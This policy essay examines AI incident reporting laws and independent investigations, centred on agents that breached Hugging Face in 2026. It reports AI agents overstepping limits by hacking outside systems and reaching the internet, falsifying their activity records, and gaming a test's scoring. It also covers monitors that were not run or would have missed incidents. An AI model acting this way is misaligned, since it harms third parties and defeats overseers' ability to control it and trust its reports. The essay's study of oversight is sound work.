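*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

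### What the laws required

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
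- A catastrophic risk comes about, which means harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

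The breach injured nobody, and Hugging Face reported nothing close to a billion dollars of damage. A fall in share prices would not have counted, because the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists lost equity value among the exclusions. The remaining ground for reporting was deception, since some agents falsified records of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to mislead the developer. OpenAI could have answered that this happened during an evaluation, though the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. The company would also have had to conclude that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, a judgement SB 53 initially leaves to the developer.

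Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

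New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will not require safety frameworks and audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but Fischer and Presta found that all three states use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, as long as this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

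*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and supports their general approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But transparency about incidents depends on which events the laws cover, and a repeat of the July breach would probably not have to be reported under any of them.

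The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. It covers events that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
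- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider each of these and find that only harm to property could fit. Even that is doubtful, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On the wording alone, OpenAI probably did not have to report anything.

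The Commission's guidelines lead to a different answer because they treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. Bastians and Herbosch infer that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, also covers breaches to which a model contributed even indirectly, and OpenAI has signed it. Neither document binds a court, so the better legal argument for their reading is based on the provision's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice interprets provisions in light of their objectives and context, and the objective here is to inform the AI Office about dangers that only the developer can see.

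Another difficulty is that the Act covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and the model behind most of the intrusion was for internal use only. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too, because otherwise it would have left out the model mainly responsible. If Sol had not been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident.

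The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident they consider material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it to anyone if there is no data breach or effect on investors.

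One bill before Congress would leave much of this gap open. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require reports of events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article. The July breach happened during such testing. The draft dates from 13 July, before the breach became public.

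### Other incidents of 2026

Companies also decided for themselves what to disclose about other incidents that year. In May, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for health statistics. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own inquiry. It has not said whether it told the AI Office.

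Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic's disclosure of a smaller incident had a larger effect. On 8 October the company told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had compromised no government system. The next day, the White House's AI task force announced that companies had to disclose security incidents involving their models and fix the cause, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to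 *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later it warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The legal force of this demand is doubtful. Congress had passed no general reporting duty to support it, and the executive branch cannot create one by announcing that reporting is mandatory. Companies that sell to the government or need its goodwill have good reason to comply anyway, but they have no fixed definition to follow and no procedure for disputing what the demand covers. In Nonet and Selznick's terms, this is closer to repressive than responsive law, even though its purpose is sensible.

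The table compares the regimes. The five-day period comes from the Code of Practice, which gives signatories two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm.

| Regime | Status | Events covered | Deadline | The July breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Three kinds that need physical or catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Not reportable, according to the state |
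| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act, by its wording | In force | Death, disruption, breach of rights, harm to property | Without undue delay | Probably not reportable |
| EU guidelines and Code of Practice | Not binding | Serious cybersecurity breaches as well | Five days for such a breach | Reportable, if Sol was on the market |
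| White House demand | Uncertain | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediate | Would be covered, but came in October |

### Events, risks and near misses

Legislators can tie a reporting duty to an event that anyone could observe or to a judgement about risk. California did the second for deceptive models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, objects in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. A company that would rather stay silent can always find a reading under which the risk did not rise materially. LawAI would replace the judgement with a list of events that developers report when they occur, whether or not harm follows:

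- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their modification or removal;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

The July breach meets at least two of these descriptions. But LawAI proposed its list after Governor Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, so it drafted the list with that breach in mind. The fact that the list covers the breach is therefore no evidence of how well it would cover the next unexpected incident.

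Companies can also miss observable events if they don't monitor for them. In early July, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what its agents had been doing for weeks. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, and would look safer. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies no longer benefit from failing to detect them.

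The late-May warning shows what a duty to report near misses could add. By then an agent had broken the rules by reaching the internet, but OpenAI has described no harm to anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Under the laws in force at the time, the authorities could first learn of the problem from the victim. An official reading a short notice in June might not have foreseen the attack either, but having to write it would have put pressure on OpenAI's staff to explain what the agent had been doing, a question they failed to ask on 5 July.

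LawAI proposes that developers report any incident, including a near miss, that they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI thinks this avoids the uncertainty of a general standard, since a company knows its own opinion. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because prosecutors would have to prove what managers thought, and managers who fear that would avoid writing it down. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a narrower test for the EU, under which a near miss counts if it indicates a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. That test brings back the judgement that LawAI wanted to remove from California's law.

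The objection that reports would flood the state is strongest here. OpenAI found that models tried increasingly complex ways of cheating during one of the training runs behind its internal model, and models elsewhere also cheat on tests. If "circumvention of the developer's controls" includes each attempt to look at a hidden file, a large developer could have to send the state thousands of reports a week, and the important ones would go unread.

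A better dividing line would be whether the effects stayed inside the test. Developers run evaluations to provoke bad behaviour where it does no damage, and requiring a report each time would discourage testing. This is presumably why SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act both have exceptions for evaluations. In July, though, the agents left the test environment, and the reason for the exception no longer applied. Legislators could require an individual report whenever a model's actions reach systems outside the test, and a periodic count, with a few examples, of attempts that the controls contained.

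Neither approach would require a report from Merrow, the imaginary developer whose tester found that a model could guide an attack on a water plant, because the model had not circumvented or attacked anything. A list of incidents is the wrong tool for reporting what a model can do. To cover such findings, LawAI would require large developers to report quarterly on catastrophic risks, including any determination that a model has reached a dangerous capability, and to send an update within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. SB 53 already requires summaries of companies' assessments of risks from internal use, but a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

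### Model or developer

SB 53 covers incidents involving a frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public data don't show whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold, although the company calls it comparable in scale to Sol. If it fell just short, the law would not have covered most of the July breach, even if someone had died. As training methods improve, developers will also be able to build models below the threshold that match today's frontier models.

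LawAI would attach the duty to the developer, so a company that qualifies as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. It would then no longer matter when a model reached the market, which was the question that made the EU case so intricate.

It would not cover a newcomer that has never trained a model above the threshold but has built an equally capable one by cheaper methods. It also doesn't specify who must report when a model misbehaves while someone else is using it, as Gemini did at the outside laboratory. The laboratory may notice first, but the developer is better placed to know whether other customers are in danger. Requiring both to report would produce some duplicates, but that is a much smaller problem than each waiting for the other.

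### Deadlines and contents

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as whether it lasts 72 hours or 15 days. OpenAI's would have started in late May if the law counts from when anyone in the company notices something wrong, but on 20 July if it counts from when responsible managers understand what happened. The first rule punishes companies for failing to connect facts known to different teams, while the second rewards that failure unless the law also requires competent detection.

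A short deadline produces reports that are partly wrong. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models included a "pre-release" one, and a week later clarified that this was an internal prototype never intended for release. By then the company had also found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Even so, Australia's experience is an argument against allowing more time. OpenAI held back its information for a month to complete its investigation, so the government could not use it to check its own portal during that time.

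A sensible rule would require a short notice quickly and a fuller account later. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 requires one report with four items: the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Developers may amend the report but do not have to. If the July breach had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI could have complied with one paragraph, and the public would still have learned far more from the company's voluntary account.

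A report should also contain what an official needs to decide whether others are in danger: which systems the model reached, whether the activity has stopped, which weakness it used, and whether the developer has warned the owners of the affected systems. The Code of Practice also lists the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, as far as the company knows them. The analysis can come later, but officials need the rest right away.

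### Who may read the reports

In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general can pass incident reports on to federal officials, state lawmakers, the governor and other state agencies with a role in the matter. They cannot share them with other developers exposed to the same failure, and LawAI says only that they arguably may share them with other states. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public receives an anonymised summary once a year, so if a generation of models lasts six months, some of the lessons in it will be two generations old.

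There are good reasons to delay publishing incident details and to restrict who sees them, but they do not justify keeping a warning from a competitor with the same weakness. A precise account of how a model broke into a system is useful to anyone who wants to do the same, at least until the owner has fixed the weakness. Companies also fear exposing trade secrets, and managers write less candidly when they expect their words to become public. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to developers at risk, sharing with agencies of other states under equivalent protections, and anonymised public findings that the office could issue at any time of year. The EU's AI Act already lets its regulators share some of what they learn with American counterparts.

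Only a few companies train frontier models, so removing names from published incident reports can protect individual employees much better than it can protect companies. For example, an account of an agent that broke into a model-hosting platform would identify the developer to anyone who follows the news.

### Safe harbours and the pilots' example

A company that reports an incident takes a legal risk. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and within four months it faced a European investigation and a Californian lawsuit. It might have faced both anyway, since Hugging Face had already gone to the police. But a developer whose near miss nobody else has noticed would have to consider what happened to OpenAI before telling anyone. A safe harbour is meant to reduce the legal risk of reporting, and aviation has the longest experience with one.

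On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

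Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts read each account, call the reporter if they need more detail, then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter. The FAA receives only the anonymised account and may not use a report to punish the person who filed it.

If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension under these conditions:

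- The reporter filed within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

NASA received roughly 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s, and the total has passed two million. These figures are good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a neutral body when the penalty is waived. They are weaker evidence that reporting reduces accidents, which have fallen for many other reasons. Analysts also cannot use them to tell how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and some file mainly to obtain the waiver.

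Legislators can copy parts of this system for AI. Aviation's protection covers hundreds of thousands of individuals, while the duties in SB 53 and the AI Act fall on a handful of companies. The closer equivalent would be a reporting channel for the engineer who saw an agent reach the internet in May, run by a body that cannot fine the employer. California's emergency office does not fill that role, because the attorney general, who enforces the law, may see the reports. US airlines must also report accidents to safety investigators, with no waiver, and voluntary confidential reports do not replace that duty.

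European rules currently give companies little protection when they report incidents. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch propose that the AI Office go further by announcing that it will treat developers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will monitor them instead of sanctioning them. The office could do this in guidance within weeks. Developers could not fully rely on that guidance, however, because the office could withdraw it and it would not bind a national court hearing a claim for damages.

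A stronger safe harbour should be set out in a statute, with limits like the FAA's. A prompt and complete report could protect a developer from regulatory fines for a near miss, but not from fines for concealment or recklessness, nor from a claim by a victim such as Hugging Face. The five-year condition would need changing, because a pilot may have few violations in a whole career, while a developer running thousands of agents may have several near misses in a month and would lose its protection almost at once. Withdrawing the protection when the same failure recurs after a report would make more sense, because it would give the company a reason to fix what it had reported.

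### The burden of reporting

Opponents of wider reporting duties object to the cost. A developer that operates worldwide may soon have to report the same event to three states, the AI Office and the White House task force, with different deadlines and definitions. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, which would remove one duplicate report if Congress or an agency adopted such a standard. OpenAI has called for common global standards on incident reporting and, since the breach, for a stronger SB 53. The largest developers evidently think they can bear the cost, but it would be harder for a company that has just trained its first frontier model and has no compliance staff. Letting such a company use a short form for the first notice would be better than exempting it, because its incidents would still be reported.

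The work of reviewing reports, which falls to the state, has had less attention. NASA can handle many reports because experienced pilots and controllers read each one and pick out the few that need an immediate alert. An emergency office that has spent decades preparing for earthquakes and fires would need people who can tell a model's routine cheating from the start of an attack. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California handles AI risk for years. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

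Broadening the definition of a reportable incident would mostly add to the backlog if there were no staff to sort the reports. Even a good analyst could do little with an alarming report without the power to ask questions, and SB 53 does not allow the Office of Emergency Services to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

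## Investigating an incident

Officials who can read an incident report but cannot investigate the incident rely mostly on the responsible company's account of what went wrong, so they may write a rule that addresses the wrong cause.

### What investigators have to establish

Before officials can safely change a rule, they need to know what happened and in what order, what caused it, which safeguards failed, and whether other developers have the same weakness.

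A timeline of an incident shows how much warning the company had. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI dated the first unauthorised message between its agents to 12 May, 68 days before its alarm went off in July. An official who knew only the July dates might see little need for a rule on detection.

The first diagnosis of an incident can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's was. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. Its researchers then reran the models from points midway through the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw, and Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence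 in a biased way and acted recklessly. A regulator who relied on the July account would have required better isolation from the internet, which would probably have prevented these incidents but would not have changed the models' readiness to cause harm in pursuit of a task.

Different safeguard failures also need different rules. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This suggests a rule on where monitoring must run. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the company's most serious incident even if it had been running, which suggests a rule on how well monitors must work.

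Finding out whether others share a weakness requires the widest access. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a test. It missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner built, and Anthropic cannot search the records of that partner's other customers. Victims may not notice an intrusion either. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

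The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has its own list of questions for investigators, including whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fix deals with the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

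### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It does not need a company's consent to investigate. People who want an investigator for AI have usually taken its procedure as their model.

**Independence.** Congress founded the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. After the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, the NTSB found that the airspace design, for which the FAA is responsible, posed an intolerable risk. If the FAA had led the inquiry, it would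 have had to reach that conclusion about itself. The NTSB's independence has limits, however, since President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, take wreckage, test parts and copy records. Congress added electronic records in 2018. If someone refuses, the NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legal demand that a federal court can enforce. It also invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to lend technical staff, because they know the equipment best. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and the board's members decide the cause.

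The NTSB states the "probable cause" of an accident but does not decide who is liable. Other authorities suspend licences and bring prosecutions. If the attorney general concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that a crash was probably an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead.

**Damages suits.** Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Families can still sue, and they can use the facts that investigators recorded. Investigators may also testify about what they saw, but the families' own experts have to prove the cause.

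**Recommendations.** The NTSB cannot change rules, but under the U.S. Code the Transportation Secretary must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusal. The NTSB publishes the answer online. Each year the Secretary must also explain to Congress any refusals and missed deadlines that concern airlines. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) ordered its agencies to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and refer serious disagreements, including those about cost, to the department's leaders. Manufacturers and airlines have no such duty to reply.

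The board can issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After the Washington collision, it issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, about ten months before its final report, and the Secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An AI investigator would need that option even more, because a developer may release two generations of models during a one-year inquiry.

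### How many recommendations succeed

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. According to its *Safety Recommendations*, in 2025 it issued 131, closed 67 as acceptably carried out, and closed 9 as unacceptable, a success rate of 88 percent among those it closed. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*, a trade press article from about 2019, gave a long-run average of more than 80 percent.

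Journalists who looked at single regulators found lower rates. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. A journalism centre counted action on 5 of 81 recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) in the railway magazine *Trains*. The counts differ partly because the NTSB's totals include recommendations to manufacturers, unions and local agencies as well as federal regulators, and because a rate based on closed recommendations excludes open ones.

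Even successful safety recommendations can take years to close. A seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022 after part of its tail control came apart. The NTSB closed three of the resulting recommendations in April 2026, 43 months after the crash, once the manufacturer had rewritten its maintenance manual. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, seven would arrive in that time.

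The duty to reply guarantees a public record of who refused or delayed, and why, but it does not guarantee action. In July 2026 the board's chair said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that all 50 recommendations from the Washington collision were necessary and that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps. Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

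### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and private experts who kept their other jobs. A department official chaired it, and the first deputy chair worked at Google.

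The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. No one was legally required to respond to its recommendations. It completed three reviews, the last of which, published in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems.

That review shows how much a board without legal powers can achieve. Microsoft cooperated, and the board still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also pressed Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how the hackers had obtained a key to its systems. But neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers stole the key.

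In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and the inquiry ended without a report.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

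On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. Two came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, under contract to METR. They set out the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned one two-day visit and then invited them back twice. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

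OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. That left out the agents' unauthorised communication during training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and what they did. OpenAI asked for the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the incident.

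Within those limits, the access was good. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, along with the messages the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. However, they had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had encrypted it and taken it out of use.

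At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their second draft, they pointed out what was missing. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and they revised their findings substantially. A two-day inquiry with no return visits would have produced a worse report, and only OpenAI's goodwill prevented that.

The inquiry corrected news reports that the agents had set out to steal the test's answers. The researchers concluded that the agents had already worked out the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off their results as legitimate.

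By agreement, the researchers did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise reached, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI investigated the safeguards itself, and according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its staff had given the agents.

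The volume of data also limited the investigation. Three people had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. A public investigator would want its own computing power and a model from a different developer.

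### The three bodies compared

| Power | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Agreement with the company |
| Who starts an inquiry | The NTSB, which must investigate every civil aviation accident | The government | The company |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | The government and the board | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions |
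| Power to compel evidence | Subpoena, entry, testing | None | None |
| Independence | Separate agency with confirmed members | Part-time members under a government department | Unpaid, but dependent on the company for access and computing |
| Control over publication | The NTSB | The government | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Protection from damages suits | Reports barred as evidence | No special bar | No special bar |
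| Duty to answer recommendations | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | None | None |

Anthropic offered METR better terms for investigating its own incidents. The agreement lasts eight weeks, with a possible extension, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could refuse to offer any.

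### Making investigations compulsory

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that legislators require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to plan how to fix what failed, and officials would check that they had done so and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry. The brief points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, but it does this to find out whether a developer broke the law, not why the model misbehaved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a permanent agency that would find root causes and make safety recommendations.

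Legislators would have to decide which incidents trigger an inquiry. They could require one whenever an action reaches systems outside the test, the same threshold as for individual reports, and let the agency choose which near misses to investigate.

METR says investigators need much more than documents. They should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the models, so a statute should require developers to keep a working copy of any model involved in an incident and let investigators run it under secure conditions.

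### Keeping the evidence

Investigators cannot subpoena records that no longer exist. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Boeing could not produce a record of who had removed the panel there, and it had already recorded over the security camera footage. Microsoft said publicly in 2023 that it no longer had the logs that might have shown how the hackers stole its key.

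The records of the OpenAI incident had similar gaps. When staff rebuilt the affected system after the outage in early July, they accidentally cleared the agents' earlier messages. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held them. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

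GovAI wants legislators to specify what developers must preserve, and CSET suggests automated data collection, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For a frontier developer, the list could include timestamped transcripts, the model's instructions, the test environment, safeguard settings, and staff messages about earlier warnings. The developer should keep a copy where its models cannot change it. Records should also be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, seven months after it happened, so a six-month retention requirement would have allowed the company to delete the evidence before anyone looked.

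Keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts from public products contain users' private conversations. Limiting the long retention period to training, testing and internal use would avoid most of the privacy problem. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, since Anthropic still had 481 million transcripts to search.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers fear that investigators will expose methods that rivals could copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. As a result, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

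The NTSB separates what investigators may see from what the public may read. Companies cannot withhold trade secrets from the board. If the board wants to publish one for safety reasons, it normally has to notify the company and hear its objections before deciding. An agency investigating AI incidents could follow the same procedure. Some of its evidence would stay secret, but only after a public body had weighed the company's interest against the public's.

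Security is a harder problem because investigators who hold a dangerous model or a working method of attack become targets themselves. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes that only people who need exploit details to evaluate or fix the problem should receive them, and that officials should justify secrecy by a specific risk and review that secrecy later. Investigators could also work on the developer's premises, as METR did, so that the model never leaves. This would give the company some control over their working conditions, so the statute would have to guarantee access.

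### Candour and prosecution

Engineers who expect prosecution have reason to say as little as possible. In March 2024, Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that focusing on the names of individual Boeing workers might discourage them from talking to the NTSB. The agency wanted to learn about the factory's procedures, not to punish anyone.

Even investigators without legal powers feel this pressure. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Compulsory access would remove that particular pressure, since a company could not refuse the next inquiry in response to a harsh report.

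A subpoena would not make employees more forthcoming. They can comply and say they remember very little, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gave company lawyers a new reason to advise silence. But full immunity would go too far for testimony, as it would for reports.

The law could protect what people tell investigators without protecting the underlying records. Prosecutors and victims could obtain transcripts and logs through the usual legal routes to prove their own case, while interviews and the investigators' opinion on the cause would stay out of court. Anyone who lied to investigators or destroyed evidence would lose the protection. The NTSB's rule covers only civil suits for damages, so copying it would not be enough. A developer may fear a regulator's fine more than a lawsuit, so legislators would also have to stop the AI regulator from using interviews to impose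 penalties, while letting it use the findings to revise its rules.

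## Turning a finding into a changed rule

Once officials know what caused an incident, they have to choose a legal instrument to respond. Their choice largely determines how soon developers must change what they do and how easily a court can undo the change. The table lists six instruments from fastest to slowest, based on how they usually work in the United States. The force column ranks how strongly each one binds, with 1 the strongest.

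| Instrument | Who can use it | Usual time | Whom it binds | Force | How people challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president or governor | Days to weeks | Agencies under that official | 5 | By suing on the ground that it exceeds the official's powers |
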